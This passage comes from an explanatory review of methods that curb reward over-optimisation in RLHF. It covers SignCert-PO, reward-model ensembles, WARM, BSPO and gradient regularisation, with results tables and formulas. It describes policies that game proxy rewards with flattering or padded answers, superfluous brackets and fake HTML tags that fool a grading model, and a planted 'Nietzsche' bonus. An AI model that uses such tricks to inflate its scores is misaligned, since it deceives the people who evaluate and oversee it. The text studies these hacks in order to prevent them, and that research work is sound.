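The tests covered summarising Reddit posts and following general instructions from AlpacaFarm, with a stronger reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano as the gold judge. The table gives the percentage of comparisons against reference answers that each policy won at the end of training. AdvPO, a 2024 method, optimises a pessimistic reward based on uncertainty in the reward model's last layer, and it needs the reward model's training data to estimate that uncertainty.

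| Task and policy | SFT | Dr. GRPO | Ensemble | Behaviour-supported | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 40.4 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 78.3 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 50.0 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 63.1 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
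| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 43.8 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO clearly beats the other methods with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy and the smaller Qwen policy on AlpacaFarm. With the 3-billion-parameter policies, its lead over the next-best result is within the variation between random seeds. With Gemma-3-27B as an independent judge, win rates for the Pythia policies were lower, but the methods ranked in the same order. SignCert-PO adds almost no training time.

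Part of the largest gain comes from avoiding the late collapse. The plain Dr. GRPO run peaked at 55.8%, so stopping it there would have brought it within about 4 points of SignCert-PO's final result. SignCert-PO also needs a strong enough KL penalty, since both kinds of run collapsed at a coefficient of 0.001. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by the gold win rate on the evaluation prompts, which a developer without a gold model cannot do.

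A further test casts some doubt on the explanation. The Pythia policy still reached 54.3% when the weights depended only on the size of the advantage and ignored the distance between features. That variant keeps the order of all above-average responses, so it cannot move a top-scoring hack below a good answer that also beat the average. Most of the gain over Dr. GRPO therefore seems to come from giving less weight to responses near the group's mean, and only about 6 points from detecting outliers like the flattering answer.

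The method can miss errors in the features the reward model has learned. Since $A_j=w^\top(h_j-\bar h)$, the formula for $\Delta_j$ simplifies to the head's norm times the absolute cosine of the angle between the head and $h_j-\bar h$. The method therefore treats a response as trustworthy if it differs from the group in exactly the direction the head rewards. If the network has learned a single feature that mixes thoroughness with length, a padded answer can have the largest possible $\Delta_j$, and no small change to the head will reveal the error. Ono and colleagues did find that $\Delta_j$ predicts which signs of $A_j$ survive random changes to the whole reward model (a rank correlation of 0.72), but random noise is unlikely to undo a bias learned from the training data.

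A trick that every response in a group uses also goes undetected, because it cancels out when the method subtracts the group's average features. Ono and colleagues point out that one badly overrated response can shift the group's mean enough to give the others the wrong sign.

With more preference data, SignCert-PO unexpectedly did worse than plain Dr. GRPO. After 20 passes of newly generated comparisons, about 2.3 million pairs, Dr. GRPO reached 64.1%, while SignCert-PO reached 56.1% at its best setting. Ono and colleagues attribute this to an overfitted reward model. These were single runs, but they show that the method can lower performance when the ordinary signs are good enough.

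### Ensembles and averaged reward models

Reward models trained from different random seeds make partly different mistakes, so disagreement between them is another sign of an unreliable score. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores of $k$ models:

$$\frac1k\sum_i r_i,\qquad \min_i r_i,\qquad \frac1k\sum_i r_i-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i(r_i).$$

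The invented scores below show when each one works, with $\lambda=0.5$.

| Answer and its three scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer: 2, 2.5, 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.42 |
| Bad answer that fools one model: 7, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Bad answer that fools all three: 4.5, 5, 5.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.92 |

The mean fails when one model makes a large enough mistake. The minimum and the variance penalty handle that case, but they fail when all the models make the same mistake.

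Coste and colleagues used ensembles of five reward models with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy. In some tests, they flipped a quarter of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 responses, they found no over-optimisation when they used the ensemble's minimum score or penalised variance, but they did find it when they used the mean score and the labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

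The ensembles were less effective with PPO. Without a KL penalty, they reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented it when the ensemble used the minimum or the variance penalty. Preventing it with a single reward model required a coefficient of 0.2, which considerably limited the policy's improvement.

How much an ensemble can help depends on how similar its members' errors are. If each member's error has variance $v$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of the mean score has variance

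$$\rho v+\frac{(1-\rho)v}{k}.$$

With $v=1$ and $\rho=0.5$, averaging five models reduces the variance to 0.6, and no number of models can bring it below 0.5. The shared error also does not increase the variance penalty, because it moves all the scores together. Coste and colleagues started every member from the same pretrained network and trained it on the same comparisons, so all five would learn any bias in those comparisons.

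Eisenstein and colleagues found that a policy trained with an ensemble still exploits misleading features when the members agree on them. Later experiments fit this. In the behaviour-supported study described below, a policy trained with a variance-penalised ensemble of four wrote answers close to the maximum length, as the plain PPO policy did. In tests by Ono and colleagues, an ensemble of three small members, chosen to keep the total size comparable, left the smallest policy worse than the SFT model. Three full-sized members did no better, with a win rate of 5.9%.

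Taking the minimum also requires the ensemble's members to share a zero point. If one model's offset for a prompt is 3 points lower than the others', its score is the minimum for nearly every answer to that prompt, and the ensemble acts like a single model. The pair-sum penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues added to reward model training addresses this.

In 2024, Ramé and colleagues proposed WARM, a variant that needs less compute. It averages the parameters of several fine-tuned reward models into one network, which scores each response in a single pass. If the models differed only in their heads, the network's score would be exactly the mean of theirs. In general it approximates the mean, so it can smooth out independent errors, but it doesn't measure disagreement and would rank the table's two bad answers above the good one. This may be why, in the comparison by Fu and colleagues, averaged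 reward models did better than plain PPO but worse than a bounded reward.

### Answers unlike the training data

Reward models are most likely to make errors together on text that their training data never covered. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* describes BSPO, a version of PPO that checks for such text token by token. The reward model keeps its original language head, which learns to predict the next token in the preference data. If the policy produces a token to which this head assigns a probability below 0.0001, the critic's target for the position after that token becomes −15, which is lower than any ordinary value. For all other tokens, the critic's target is the usual one.

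Suppose the critic predicts 1.2 before an unsupported token and −15 after it. Without the KL penalty, the prediction error at that token is −16.2. The $\lambda$ in generalised advantage estimation determines how much of this error reaches the policy. With $\lambda=0$, the token's advantage is the full −16.2. With $\lambda=0.95$, if the next token is ordinary and the prediction returns to 1.2, the next error of +16.2 cancels most of the first and leaves an advantage of −0.81.

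There is good evidence that unsupported tokens mark unreliable scores. In three PPO runs, the researchers paired the policy's responses with the initial model's and compared the proxy's preferences with the gold model's. The two agreed on 72% to 76% of pairs when the responses contained only supported tokens, and on 58% to 62% when they contained unsupported ones. Under plain PPO, unsupported tokens became much more common as the gold reward fell. BSPO kept them rare, and its gold reward kept rising with all three sizes of proxy, from 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

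In another test, which had no gold reward model, GPT-4o judged policies trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The plain PPO policy beat the initial model in 50.8% of comparisons after 79 steps and 46.8% after 158. Using the minimum reward across an ensemble raised these win rates to 53.2% and 51.8%, and BSPO raised them to 57.5% and 61.5%.

BSPO assumes that the reward model is right about familiar text, which is often untrue. Hacked answers can consist of ordinary prose, like the reply about Caribbean beaches, and false statements rarely need unusual words. BSPO can also err the other way, since a good answer may need a term that the preference data lack. Ono and colleagues, using their own implementation, got correspondingly uneven results. BSPO was the best method for the smaller Qwen policy on summaries, but for the larger one it ended 27 points below plain Dr. GRPO.

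### Hacks on a sharp peak

Some hacks depend on small details. A judge model may give full marks to a wrong answer inside a particular pattern of brackets and none to the same answer without that pattern. A slightly different policy then gets a much lower reward, so the hacked policy sits on a sharp peak of the reward. The reward for clear writing changes less between similar policies, because many of them write about equally clearly.

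Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use this difference to steer training. If $J(\theta)$ is the policy's average proxy reward, they maximise

$$J(\theta)-\kappa\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2,$$

where $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient is zero at the very top of any peak, but noisy updates keep the policy moving around it. If the reward falls by $\frac12ax^2$ at a distance $x$ from the top, the squared gradient there is $a^2x^2$. At a distance of 0.1, this is 0.01 for a gentle peak with $a=1$ and 100 for a sharp one with $a=100$.

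Computing the penalty's own gradient exactly would be expensive. Ackermann and colleagues take a small trial step along the gradient $g$, recompute the gradient on the same responses and use the difference:

$$\tfrac12\nabla\|g(\theta)\|^2\approx\frac{g(\theta+\varepsilon g)-g(\theta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

In one of their set-ups, this lengthened the update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the responses takes 7.4 seconds.

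**The flatness argument.** Their theory links sharpness to errors in the reward model. Suppose that true reward changes gradually, so that two similar responses never differ by more than $m$. If the proxy scores of such a pair differ by more than $K$, and $K$ is greater than $m$, the proxy must be wrong about the pair. When a fraction $P$ of the policy's response pairs are like this, the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

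$$2\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(m)\big)^2P.$$

For $K=3$, $m=0.5$ and $P=0.1$, the excess is at least 0.022. Flat regions contain fewer such pairs, so this source of error is smaller there.

The proof that flat regions contain fewer wrong rankings covers policies that choose points in a continuous space with normally distributed noise, which language models do not do. Similarity between texts is also hard to define. Adding "not" to a sentence or getting one digit wrong in mathematics can turn a good answer into a bad one. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and rely on experiments to fill them.

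The table gives win rates on AlpacaFarm for Qwen2.5 policies. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preference labels and judged the results. Each run stopped early, based on its training win rate. A reference reset makes the current policy the new reference model for the KL penalty at regular intervals.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
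| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation, no KL penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation performed best at every policy size, though by less than 2 points for the two smaller policies. In repeated runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, it helped most when the reward model was weak, while reference resets did slightly better with the most accurate reward model.

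The gains were larger when a language model graded school mathematics problems. Although the judge had the correct answer in its prompt, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained without regularisation learned to cause grading errors with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags, and its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Accuracy rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and to 67.8% with gradient regularisation. In a similar run with a smaller policy, the gradient norm rose as the hacking began, so it could serve as a warning signal during training.

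Reference resets gave their best results on summaries, where they raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy from 62.2% to 78.1%. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this gain to a fall in the gradient norm late in each interval, when the reward model's loss on the policy's responses also fell. But results from different papers are hard to compare. Ackermann's run with an ordinary KL penalty ended at 62.2%, while Ono and colleagues' Dr. GRPO run ended at 21.0% with the same task, policy size and gold model. A difference in set-up can therefore affect the win rate more than any of the methods in this section.

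A flat region is not necessarily a good one. In the length example, the proxy reward rises at a constant rate, so there is no sharp peak to avoid. A policy that always gives the same hacked answer also has a gradient close to zero, since every sample earns the average reward. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could even cause reward hacking if the proxy has flat but wrong maxima, though they did not see this happen.

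### Penalising shortcut tokens

An earlier blog post, *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF*, applied the same intuition to single tokens. In fluent text, using one word more often should not improve the answer much, so a token with an exceptionally high advantage is probably a shortcut. At every position, the method computes the advantage of the policy's most probable token. If that advantage is far above those of the sampled tokens, an extra term in the update makes the token less likely.

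The test used GPT-2 small and a reward for positive sentiment that normally ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 but jumped to 1.0 whenever the text contained the word "Nietzsche". The word appeared in 85% of the texts from 50 policies trained with ordinary PPO and 26% of the texts from 50 policies trained with the new method. Average sentiment without the bonus was about the same for both groups. In a separate check on ten ordinary PPO policies, those that had learned to exploit the bonus were at much steeper peaks, especially with respect to the network's last layer.

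Training took 1.5 to 2.4 times as long, and the author describes the experiment as a proof of concept. One reader objected that the experiment suited the algorithm too well, because the flaw was a single token and the method penalises one token at a time. Another questioned whether hacks stay fragile as policies become more capable. Landing a plane on an aircraft carrier is risky for a pilot who needs ten seconds to react, but safe for one who can correct every mistake within a tenth of a second. A capable policy might likewise find hacks that still work when it makes small mistakes.
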